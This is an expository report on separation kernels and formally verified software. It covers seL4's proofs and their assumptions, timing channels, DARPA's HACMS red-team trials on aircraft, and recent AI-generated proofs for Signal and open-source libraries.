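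PikeOS, from the German company SYSGO, is a commercial rival to INTEGRITY-178B. Muen began as the work of two students in Switzerland. AdaCore's *Muen Separation Kernel Written in SPARK* (2013) reports that an early version had under 3,000 lines of SPARK, a language designed for proving things about programs, plus 300 lines of assembly.

| | INTEGRITY-178B | PikeOS | Muen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, in the 2017 survey | No figure found | Under 10,000 | About 4,000 |
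| Source code | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Main evidence | Proof about information flow in a model of the kernel; government evaluation | Common Criteria certificates, which SYSGO says it keeps renewing | Proof that the kernel's code is free of run-time errors |

Muen's proof applies directly to the source code, so it doesn't depend on people comparing a model with the code. But it shows only that the kernel has no run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflows, which is a much weaker property. A kernel without such errors could still give one component access to another's memory. The Muen project says it is still verifying the kernel's other properties.

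Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) lists many of the aircraft that use separation kernels. According to Green Hills, INTEGRITY-178B runs safety-critical software on the F-35 fighter and the C-130J transport. It also runs cockpit displays on the Sikorsky S-92 helicopter. A supplier chose a newer version for a US Navy combat training system that handles four encrypted channels at once, from unclassified to Top Secret. PikeOS runs the loadmaster's workstation on the Airbus A400M transport and the cockpit electronics planned for the H160M military helicopter.

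Some designers build the separation kernel into the processor itself. Rockwell Collins' *Turnstile* (2007), another guard for classified networks, uses an NSA-certified processor of this kind. Only a small "guard kernel" needs the most rigorous analysis, and separate, less trusted parts handle the network protocols. This design is much closer to what Rushby wanted than the ACCAT Guard was.

### Why the government withdrew its profile

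The NSA withdrew the separation-kernel profile in 2011, the same year as the second INTEGRITY-178B report. The NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes this to difficulties with cost, complexity, scale and keeping certificates current when evaluators applied the profile to complex commodity computers. In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code to design, build and certify a system at EAL6, or $10 million for a 10,000-line kernel. Their employers were promoting a competing approach, so they had a reason to choose a high figure.

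The NSA also objected to certifying a kernel apart from the system around it. It had already encountered this problem while advising builders of military equipment. The NSA's January 2009 *IA Guidance Executive Summary* covers four ways of using a separation kernel. Its only advice for one of them was to redesign the system, because no reasonable guidance could counter the threat.

No equivalent certificate replaced the profile. According to Aviation Today, the NSA stopped supporting the certification of operating systems and began looking at the evidence for each complete system instead. It still called separation kernels "sound design choices for security-critical systems" and told developers to keep consulting the old profile. The European certMILS project has since drafted a new profile, which Schulz, Hohenegger and colleagues discuss in *MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel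 Protection Profile Draft*. In the United States, NIAP's *Protection Profile for Virtualization* (2025) covers products that run virtual machines, a related but broader category.

The vendors disagree about how much the old certificate still matters. A SYSGO spokesman told Aviation Today that, as far as the company knew, nobody had maintained it since 2011, so any flaw found later would remain in the certified version. Green Hills conceded the point but called it irrelevant, because customers get newer versions with documentation of the same standard. It added that no one had ever published a vulnerability in INTEGRITY-178B. That record is some evidence of security, but few outside researchers can obtain a closed product that runs mostly in military aircraft. Customers who use the newer versions also rely on the vendor's evidence and their own review of it rather than on the certificate.

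### Covert channels and keys

A separation kernel can block every forbidden memory access and still leak information through timing. Green Hills Software's *INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel Security Target* (2010) defines one such leak, called jitter. If a program calls the kernel just before its partition's turn ends, the kernel has to finish the call, so the next partition starts late. Suppose spyware in the first partition makes a slow call to signal a one and no call to signal a zero. A cooperating program in the next partition can read the bits by checking a clock when its turn starts. If the timetable repeats 100 times a second, this could carry up to 100 bits per second.

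That is a tiny rate by the standards of ordinary networks, but encryption keys are tiny too. The time needed to leak a key is its length divided by the channel's rate:

| Channel rate | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| 1 bit per minute | 4 hours 16 minutes |
| 1 bit per hour | 10 days 16 hours |

A one-megabyte document would take about three months to leak at one bit per second. A channel that is too slow for stealing documents can still leak the key that protects them. An attacker who has 200 of the key's 256 bits can find the other 56 by trying every combination on enough computers.

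Replacing keys frequently limits how much of each key a channel can leak. If the device changes its key every day and the owner wants at least 128 bits of it to stay secret, the channel must carry fewer than 128 bits a day, or less than about one bit every 11 minutes. Keys that stay in use for years require a far slower channel or none at all.

The kernel can remove the jitter by starting every turn late enough for the slowest call to finish. If turns last 10 milliseconds and the slowest call takes 0.1 milliseconds, this wastes about 1 percent of the processor's time. NIAP found that INTEGRITY-178B could eliminate most covert channels and slow the rest to any rate the owner chose, with some loss of performance. But the manual had no instructions for calculating the settings. Customers who needed a specific limit had to make special arrangements with Green Hills, which didn't normally give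 them its analysis of the channels.

Shared caches are harder to deal with. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. One program can push another's data out of it, and the other program can detect this because its next read takes longer. The 2011 evaluation tested the system only with the larger of the processor's caches switched off. NIAP expected some customers to turn it on to gain speed, and warned that this could have serious security implications.

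## Proving that a kernel enforces isolation

The proof for INTEGRITY-178B covered only a model of the kernel's code. The developers of seL4, a microkernel from Australia, proved theorems about the code itself. They wrote the kernel between 2004 and 2009 and later released it and its proofs as open source. It is now used in satellite software and military systems. *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (Heiser, 2026) reports that it also runs in NIO electric cars.

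seL4 can divide a computer into fixed compartments, as a separation kernel does, but it also lets programs start other programs and pass on access rights while the machine is running. This makes it more useful and harder to verify. All of these access rights take the form of capabilities.

### Capabilities

A *capability* is an unforgeable token that identifies one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and specifies what its holder may do to the object. In seL4, a program can't do anything to an object without presenting a capability for it.

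Suppose a camera program must pass pictures to an encryption program and have no other contact with the rest of the machine. The two programs share one channel, and the camera program has a capability to send on it while the encryption program has a capability to receive from it. The kernel stores these capabilities in tables that the programs can't write to, and each program refers to a capability by its position in its own table.

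When the camera program asks to send a picture using entry 3, the kernel looks up that entry, finds the channel and the right to send, and delivers the picture. If the program tries to receive using entry 3, it gets an error. An attacker who takes over the camera program still can't reach the network card, because nothing in the program's table refers to the card. Making up an entry number doesn't help, since the kernel will find nothing there.

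A program can give another program a copy of its capability, with the same rights or fewer, and revoke it later. Most operating systems instead grant access based on who is asking, which causes a problem called the *confused deputy*. Suppose a compiler has permission to write to system files because it keeps a log there. A malicious user tells it to save its output over the password file. The operating system checks the compiler's permissions, not the user's, and allows the write. With capabilities, the user would have to supply a capability for the output file, and she doesn't have one for the password file. Heiser counts INTEGRITY and PikeOS among the systems that lack this protection.

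Capabilities also control the kernel's use of memory. When the machine starts, seL4 gives capabilities for all free memory to the first program, which shares them out. A program must supply the memory for any new channel it asks the kernel to create, so it can't use up kernel memory that other programs need.

### From security properties to machine code

The proof links five descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one before.

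| Description | Contents | What the link to the row above rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Security properties | Integrity: no program changes data without authorisation. Confidentiality: no program learns data without authorisation | – |
| Abstract specification | What each kernel operation does | Designs that let programs get around their capabilities |
| Executable specification | How the kernel does it, including its data structures | Faulty algorithms, missing checks on what programs ask for |
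| C code | The program that the developers wrote | Buffer overflows, invalid pointers, memory leaks, endless loops |
| Binary | The instructions that the processor runs | Errors and back doors that the compiler adds |

The links between the specifications and the C code are proofs of *refinement*. A detailed description refines a simpler one if it allows only behavior that the simpler one also allows. For example, the abstract specification allows any program that is ready to run to go next. The executable specification narrows this to the ready program with the highest priority, with programs of equal priority taking turns. The C code follows the same rule using arrays and pointers. Since it always picks a program that is ready, it obeys the abstract specification.

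Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2010), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, explain how to prove this for every possible run. Let *s* be a state of the C program and σ a state of the specification. The team defined a relation R(*s*, σ), which holds when the two states match, for example when a linked list in the C program's memory contains the same items as a set in the specification. They then proved this for every step the kernel can take:

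If R(*s*, σ) holds and the code can go from *s* to *s*′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(*s*′, σ′) holds.

If the states match at the start, they match after every step. The model lets user programs change anything they have access to, in any way, so the proof covers malicious programs too.

Most of the difficulty lies in finding facts that are true before and after every step, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. The team proved about 80 of these *invariants*. The invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the proof that links the two specifications.

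Integrity carries over from the specification to the code. If the specification never lets a program change another's memory without permission, the code can't either. Confidentiality is harder to prove. Suppose a specification lets an operation return any number. Code that returns part of another program's encryption key meets this specification but still leaks the key. The team therefore had to prove a form of noninterference, a property defined by comparing what a program can observe in different runs. This took another 3.5 person-years.

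Automatic tools translate the kernel's C code and its compiled binary into a common language, then check piece by piece that the two behave the same way. The owner therefore doesn't have to trust the compiler, which is far larger than the kernel and could contain a back door.

### What the proof cost and what it found

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language in 2010. Klein and colleagues spent about two and a half person-years designing, writing and testing it, and about 20 on the proof. The seL4 proof itself took 11 of those 20 person-years, and tools and libraries that other projects could reuse took the other nine. The proof ran to 200,000 lines. It has since grown to well over a million as the team has extended it to more properties and processors.

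Proving that the executable specification refined the abstract one led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Around half of these fixed mistakes in the design or its algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier. The proof about the C code then uncovered 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16. Most came from typos, misread specifications or code that a programmer had forgotten to update. Many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

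Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (2010), puts the cost at $350 per line of code, or $700 including the tools and abandoned experiments. He compares this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6, though he admits the comparison isn't entirely fair because an evaluation involves more than verification. The figures still suggest that anyone who would otherwise pay for EAL6 could afford a proof of this kind.

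Some later changes to the kernel require far more work on the proof than others. When the team added an operation that combined several existing ones, updating the proof took less than a person-week. Another change affected under 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions about capabilities throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. The effort this can take discourages developers from adding features, which helps keep the kernel small.

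### Which versions have which proofs

Only certain versions of seL4 are verified, and only on certain processors. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 doesn't guarantee a verified kernel. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements. In the table, "Code" means that the C code refines the abstract specification.

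| Version | Code | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Real-time version, 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No |
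| Real-time version, 32-bit Arm | Design only | No | No | No |

Even within a row, the proofs apply to particular settings and, in some cases, particular boards. On 32-bit Arm, for example, the proofs are complete for one board, but a newer board has only the proof about the code. The RISC-V and x86 proofs also leave out the *fast path*, an optimised routine for the most common messages.

The two 2026 results come from Proofcraft (2026), a company run by members of the original team. On 21 August it announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, which completed the security proofs for that processor family. The work was difficult partly because this version supports virtual machines and floating-point arithmetic, which both leave data in processor registers that can stay there when the kernel switches to another program. The team needed new proof techniques to show that the next program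 can't learn anything from that data. People who run the kernel on 64-bit Arm still have to trust the compiler, because nobody has completed the proof about the binary.

On 29 June Proofcraft announced that it had verified the code of the real-time version on RISC-V. This version is called MCS, for "mixed-criticality systems", which run critical and less critical programs on one processor. In MCS, a program needs a capability to use processor time. A network driver might get 2 microseconds out of every 10, so it can interrupt a critical control program often enough to avoid losing data but can't make that program miss its deadlines. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

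All of these proofs are for a single processor core, so a fully verified seL4 can't yet use every core of a modern server processor. To use several cores, the developers plan to run a separate copy of the kernel on each one, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proof of that arrangement for late 2028.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems apply to a real machine. The main ones are:

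- **Correct hardware.** The processor and memory have to behave as the model predicts. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change, which the model treats as impossible.
- **Correct assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm handle entering and leaving the kernel and controlling the hardware directly. People have reviewed these lines, but the proof doesn't cover them.
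- **Correct cache and address handling.** The kernel has to clear the processor's caches and stored address translations at the right moments.
- **Correct boot code.** About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into its starting state, and the proof begins only after they have run.
- **Well-behaved devices.** Any device that uses direct memory access (DMA) could overwrite the kernel. The owner has to leave out such devices or verify their drivers. An IOMMU can restrict them, but no verified configuration includes one.
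- **A specification that means what people think it means.** The security proofs help here, because their statements are much shorter than the specification of the whole kernel. But people still have to read them. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to teach it.

The software that checks the proof could also be wrong, but this is a smaller worry because its core is small and researchers have used it to check many other proofs.

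The confidentiality proof also applies only between groups of programs called domains, which take turns on a timetable. Until June 2026 developers had to build one permanent timetable into the kernel. They can now load different ones, for instance to give virtual machines longer turns while they start up. Another condition is a heavy restriction for many systems. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) explains that the theorem required the owner to switch off interrupts from devices, so drivers had to keep checking whether their devices needed attention.

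These assumptions have failed in practice. In November 2012 the team completed its first confidentiality proof and warned that the proof wouldn't detect a leak through processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month, researcher Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor for which the team had verified the kernel. The processor keeps a record that helps programs coordinate their use of memory, and the kernel didn't clear it when switching programs, so one program could conceivably have used it to signal to another. The theorem was still true of the model, which had left out this part of the processor. The team then used a more detailed model to look for other state of this kind.

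Joanna Rutkowska, a security researcher working on the secure desktop system Qubes, described a more serious attack in The Invisible Things' *On Formally Verified Microkernels (and on attacking them)* (2010). An attacker first breaks into a network card over the internet and replaces its built-in software. When the computer restarts, the card attacks the mechanism that is supposed to load a genuine kernel. The attacker gains full control without touching the machine or needing a bug in the verified code. Rutkowska argued that assuming "we trust the hardware" excludes some remote attacks from a proof, as well as physical ones.

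Klein replied that the team had verified seL4 for small devices whose makers control all the hardware, and that it hadn't claimed to prove security. For ordinary PCs, he agreed with most of what she wrote. Someone who installs seL4 on a PC full of other companies' chips therefore can't rely on the proof alone and needs separate evidence about those chips.

### Timing channels and time protection

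The proofs can't rule out timing channels because their model of the processor doesn't include time. The model follows the official definition of the instruction set, which specifies what each instruction computes but not how long it takes. Two runs that are identical in the model can therefore take different amounts of time on a real chip, even though the kernel enforces every rule in its specification.

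Qian Ge and colleagues designed *time protection* to close these channels in the kernel. Its principle is that programs in different domains may share hardware whose state affects speed only if the kernel resets it between them. *Two Interfaces for seL4 Kernel Verification* (Sison, 2026) describes the two methods this requires.

The kernel can partition the larger caches. The physical address of data determines where these caches store it, so the kernel can give each domain memory that uses a different part of the cache. This technique, called *cache colouring*, wastes some memory because the hardware fixes the number and size of the parts.

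The smallest caches, and other parts inside the core that speed it up, can't be divided this way, so the kernel has to flush (clear) them each time it switches domains. The time a flush takes can depend on what the last program did, so the kernel also makes every switch take as long as the slowest one would, as a separation kernel can do to remove jitter.

Ge tested these methods on x86 and Arm processors. They worked where the hardware supported them, and waiting in software was effective. But the processors had no instruction to flush many parts of the core, and some of these parts couldn't be switched off either, so some channels couldn't be closed. On x86, the only way to flush the smallest cache was to flush all the larger ones too, which took too long. On such processors, changes to the kernel can reduce timing leaks but can't eliminate them.

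Researchers at the University of New South Wales and ETH Zürich have since built the missing features into Cheshire, a RISC-V research platform. One new instruction flushes everything inside the core and then waits until a set time. The largest cache can be divided into parts of different sizes, and the kernel can flush each part separately.

These features also make a proof more practical. Without a flush instruction, the kernel can try to push out old data by loading new data over it. To prove this works, the team would need to know exactly how the processor chooses which data to replace, which manufacturers are unlikely to disclose. With the instruction, the team only has to assume it works as described and prove that the kernel uses it correctly.

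That proof is unfinished. One remaining task is to show that the C code stays within the right part of memory whenever the executable specification does. Liang (2025) took this on in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*. Until the proof is complete, even the version of seL4 with the strongest proofs has no theorem that rules out timing leaks. Murray and van Oorschot add that the timetable introduced for the confidentiality proof might have created some timing channels.

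### Is seL4 the most highly assured kernel?

The seL4 Foundation claims that its kernel has the highest level of assurance in the world. Its *seL4 Proofs* bases this claim on proofs that reach down to the binary and cover complete behaviour instead of particular kinds of bug, and on a small, well-tested core that checks most of them. The Foundation also reports that, since the first proof in 2009, nobody has found a defect in the verified code that breaks a proved property. Over the same period, people did find defects in the boot code, in assumptions about hardware and in unverified versions, such as the multicore one. The same developers wrote the verified and unverified code, so this contrast is good evidence that the proof accounts for the difference.

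The claim seems right for seL4's 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V versions if it concerns published evidence about a kernel's code. INTEGRITY-178B went through government attack tests that seL4's proofs can't replace, but its proof covered only a model of the kernel, not its code. The claim is weaker for x86, where seL4 has no security proofs, and doesn't extend to machines that use several cores. CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale, has a proof for several cores, though its design is simpler and slower than seL4's.

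Heiser goes further and says seL4 is defensibly "the world's most secure OS". This is harder to accept, partly because he explains in the same white paper that seL4 isn't an operating system. It has no file system, network software or device drivers. Owners have to add these, and critics object that a proof about the kernel does little to show that the complete system is secure. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, similarly argued in a keynote for the seL4 Foundation's summit (2026) that every component can behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

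The best reply is a design whose security doesn't depend on most of its programs. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to either of two classified networks, one at a time, and must never let information pass between them, even if both networks are hostile and working together. The device routes traffic using a copy of Linux, which has around a million lines of code, too many to verify. But each copy can reach only one network, even if attackers control it. When the user switches networks, a small manager program shuts down that copy, clears the network cards and starts a fresh copy connected to the other network. Apart from the kernel and the code that sets up the system, only the manager has to be correct, and it has about 2,000 lines.

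This answers much of the objection, since a kernel proof can reduce the code that must be trusted from a million lines to a few thousand. Klein's example also shows how easily the guarantee can be lost. The device needed an IOMMU to control the network cards, so it ran on an x86 version of seL4 that had no proof at the time. The team also had not yet verified that its simplified security analysis matched the detailed design.

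The initial setup can go wrong too. According to *seL4 in Australia*, even a system with two programs and one channel involves about 50 kernel objects. If the setup code gives the camera program a capability for the network card by mistake, even a correct kernel will let the program use the card. The developers therefore built a tool that sets up the capabilities from a written description, and proved it correct on 32-bit Arm.

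The objection is strongest for programs that have to handle secrets. The encryption program in the earlier example needs access to both the pictures and the key. If it sends the pictures unencrypted over a channel it is allowed to use, no kernel can detect the mistake, so someone has to verify the program as well as the kernel.

Sison found an obstacle to doing so. Programmers rely on the seL4 manual, which describes in English what each operation does for the program that calls it. The existing proofs show that the code matches the abstract specification, but nobody had proved that the operations in the specification behave as the manual describes. This is hardest to prove for operations that wait. A program may ask for a message and sleep until another program sends one, and any number of unrelated events can happen in between. A proof has to show that none of these events disturbs anything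 the sleeping program depends on. In 2026, Sison's group had almost finished such proofs for a few cases.

The same university is building LionsOS, an operating system for seL4 made of components small enough to verify separately. Its driver for one network controller has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. Heiser expects the verification to be complete in 2027. LionsOS is meant for devices with a fixed job, such as payment terminals and vehicles, where the designers can decide in advance which components may communicate.

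## Verified software under attack

Most of the evidence for seL4 comes from people who worked on it, but the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid professional attackers to try to break into vehicles running it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes this work, called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). All three managed the program for DARPA, so they had an interest in its success, but they also report what they left out.

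### An experiment with two aircraft

The attackers, known as the Red Team, had all the source code and design documents but could not touch the vehicles. DARPA focused on remote attacks because one such attack can hit many vehicles at once. It also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

The aircraft team worked on a hobbyist's quadcopter, which any researcher could study, and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. The Red Team first spent six weeks attacking the original versions. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The Red Team also got into the helicopter's computer system and from there reached the flight computer. By 2013 the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers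 had thought the helicopter was immune to such attacks.

The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language designed to prevent memory errors such as buffer overflows. They also proved three things about the whole system:

- It has no memory errors.
- It discards any message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authenticated sender.
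- Any valid message that reaches it will eventually take effect at the motors.

Nobody could rewrite all of a military helicopter's software this way, so Boeing's engineers rebuilt the software on its mission computer in stages. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, gives a simplified account and compares the method to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. The engineers first moved the existing software, including Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into isolated parts. They then replaced the part that communicates with the ground station with small programs written in Ivory, and left the camera software on Linux. An attacker who took over the camera could still send bad data to the mission software, which checked it, but could not reach the flight computer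 directly.

| Target | What the attackers had | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Original aircraft | Six weeks, with code and documents | Control of both |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | The same time and information | No break-in |
| Both aircraft, with seL4 | The same, then full administrator rights on the camera's Linux system | No remote break-in; they destroyed the quadcopter's camera software but could not get out of its partition |
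| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software, and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance | Control of some subsystems, with no effect on safe flight |
| Quadcopter at the DEF CON hacker convention, 2021 | An open invitation to visitors | No break-in, according to Air Force Magazine |

In the most informative test, DARPA gave the Red Team administrator rights on Linux. Linux has so many flaws that a determined attacker will probably find a way to get these rights. The Red Team could run any code it liked next to the flight-critical software but still could not disturb it.

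HACMS is weaker evidence about the value of proof in particular, because the original quadcopter had no security and the researchers added authentication, a safer language and isolated partitions along with the proofs. A careful team using ordinary methods might have stopped the same attackers with the same design, and the programme had no aircraft built that way for comparison. A military aircraft might also face much stronger attackers. The Red Team had six weeks, while an operation at RAND's OC4 level has a hundred people and a year.

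The tests did not cover several kinds of attack. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain that the aircraft obey any command from an authorised user, including one to crash, so anyone who stole the operator's credentials would control them. Anyone can also jam the radio link. The researchers assumed that the encryption was sound, and seL4's proofs did not cover timing channels.

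Parts of the software had no proof either. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system, which the team accepted because outsiders could reach that computer only through the mission computer. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was unverified. Ivory prevents memory errors but doesn't guarantee that a program steers correctly. The argument that these parts together made the aircraft secure was still informal.

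### Where people find bugs in verified software

Tests of compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, provide the comparison that HACMS lacked. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported results from testing CompCert and several ordinary compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs.

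Csmith found 325 bugs across the compilers it tested, and Fisher and colleagues point out that some of them were in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which had no proof at the time, and in its model of the hardware. Every other compiler also had bugs in the middle stages of translation, but Regehr found none in those stages of CompCert after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that the proof made the difference, since all the compilers faced the same kind of test.

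*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate work across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most of the bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools.

Where verified software meets someone else's code, its proof relies on assumptions about that code, just as seL4's proofs rely on the boot code. For example, a database may be correct only if the operating system has saved its data when it reports that it has.

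A more recent case involves Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs, revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The theorem about zlib was still true, but anyone running the program was exposed to the flaw.

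Knowing where these bugs tend to occur makes them easier to find. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that focused on the boundaries, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

### The cost of proof

People rarely prove software correct, mainly because it takes so much work. Fisher and colleagues list a cryptographic program of 407 lines that needed 14,400 lines of proof. They also list a small hypervisor, a program that runs virtual machines, with 2,000 lines of code that needed 18,500 lines of proof and a year of one person's work. Verifying seL4 took far longer. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide.

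Fisher and colleagues also advised against verifying code that already exists, which ruled out nearly all the software people use. The programmers who wrote that code made thousands of choices without a proof in mind, and the verifiers have to work out what each part was supposed to do.

*Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a US defence department presentation, reports that the US military had moved HACMS-style methods into more than 20 of its procurement programmes by 2026. Shull calls it a misconception that the cost has to be prohibitive, but lists a shortage of experts among the obstacles. One proposal is to let programmes start with automated checks, such as those for memory errors, and move to full proofs only where needed.

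AI reduces the need for expert labour. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. A model that produces nonsense does no harm, he wrote, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Ordinary AI-written code has no equivalent check.

The price of verification has already fallen a long way. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that verified curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library used in the messaging app Signal, without changing its code. This took 11.4 hours and cost $467 in AI usage fees. Klein estimated $350 a line for seL4, so the same money would have paid for little more than one line of that kernel. The comparison makes CryptoProver look cheaper than it was, because people first had to supply a description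 of what the library's public functions should do and a set of trusted mathematical facts. The proof also covers only the library's portable version, not the faster ones that use special processor instructions.

A harder trial is under way on WireGuard, which encrypts network connections in the Linux kernel. RAND is funding an attempt to use AI tools to verify about 1,200 lines of the code that sets up each connection. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, the project will produce either a finished proof or a detailed account of where the tools failed.

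### AlphaProof Code and Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaProof Code proved security properties of a much larger target, libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) call these the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

Earlier work on such protocols mostly concerned their design. A sound design doesn't help if a programmer forgets to erase an old key, so DeepMind worked on the instructions that the processor runs:

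1. Researchers and AI models wrote Signal's security goals as formal specifications in Lean, and people reviewed every one.
2. The team compiled the library with the standard Rust compiler for 64-bit Arm processors. It also had a formal description of what each processor instruction does.
3. AI agents wrote proofs that the compiled program meets the specifications.
4. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepted or rejected each one.

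As with seL4's proofs about its binary, nobody has to trust the compiler.

The theorems cover how two people's devices agree on a first secret key and how they keep changing keys during the conversation. The properties include *forward secrecy*, which means a thief who steals today's keys can't read last month's messages, and *post-compromise security*, which means later key changes shut out an attacker who had temporary access to a device.

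The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust, a ratio of about 250 to one. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), DeepMind's shorter announcement, gives the size of the proof only as "over three million lines", which would still make the ratio more than 100 to one. No person could read the whole proof, and none needs to, since Lean's kernel checks it. People do need to check the 26,000 trusted lines, because an error there could make a correct proof worthless.

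*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, a report on the news site VPNLab, says the project took four weeks. The AI agents flagged about 1 percent of the proof for human review and found no new flaws in the code.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that DeepMind verified a small program built around Signal's libsignal library for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. The proofs leave out the phone apps, group chats, key generation and side channels, and they assume that the underlying ciphers are sound. An attacker who takes over someone's phone can still read the messages on its screen, even though the theorems hold.

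### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Theorem, a formal-methods company, chose a simpler property and proved it for far more software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), they did this because AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that all of them came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. The 180 million lines average nearly 1.5 million per library.

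The method turns tests into proofs. For fuzzing, a library needs a small test program that passes each random input to its functions. A fuzzer runs this program as many times as it can and watches for crashes. Claude's proofs show, for example, that a single-threaded test program, compiled for RISC-V processors, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Fuzzing cannot establish this because there are too many inputs to try. Even at a length of 100 bytes, there are 256¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is more than 10²⁴⁰.

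Such a theorem does not cover longer inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or functions that the test program never calls. The same library compiled for an Arm phone or an x86 server consists of different instructions, so the theorem does not automatically apply there. It also does not show that the library gives the right answers, so an image library that turned every picture upside down could still satisfy it.

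Memory errors are still a sensible place to start, since attackers often use them to take control of a program. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and patched some of them before completing the proof.

Both projects used AI to verify existing code. Only nine years earlier, Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code. But Chaudhuri, who worked on the Signal proofs, said the method is still a long way from covering all the world's software, and Google described it as computationally demanding.

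### Verified parts in commercial clouds

Cloud companies have started with cryptography, where the code is compact and a public standard defines the right answer. Microsoft is writing new algorithms in the language Rust and verifying them in Lean for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and the Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how one tool chain turns the Rust code into a mathematical model, people and AI agents turn the standard into a specification, and a proof shows that the model meets the specification.

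*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust. The proofs show that the Rust code is free of memory errors, never halts unexpectedly and computes what the standard requires. Some of this code is experimental, so these line counts don't measure how much verified software Azure's customers use.

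Amazon Web Services (AWS) verified a fast routine for decrypting stored data with the algorithm AES-XTS. This kind of code is easy to get wrong. According to AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS*, the routine has to handle data from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes long, with special steps when the data doesn't fill a whole number of blocks. Programmers had written out five copies of its main loop to make it faster. Testing could easily miss a bug that appears only at certain lengths, but a proof covers every length.

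AWS uses the algorithm in its disk storage service and in the Nitro cards inside its servers, but that alone doesn't show that the verified routine runs there. The software that manages the machines and decides who may use the keys is much larger than the cipher, and a flaw in it can expose the data even if the cryptography is correct.

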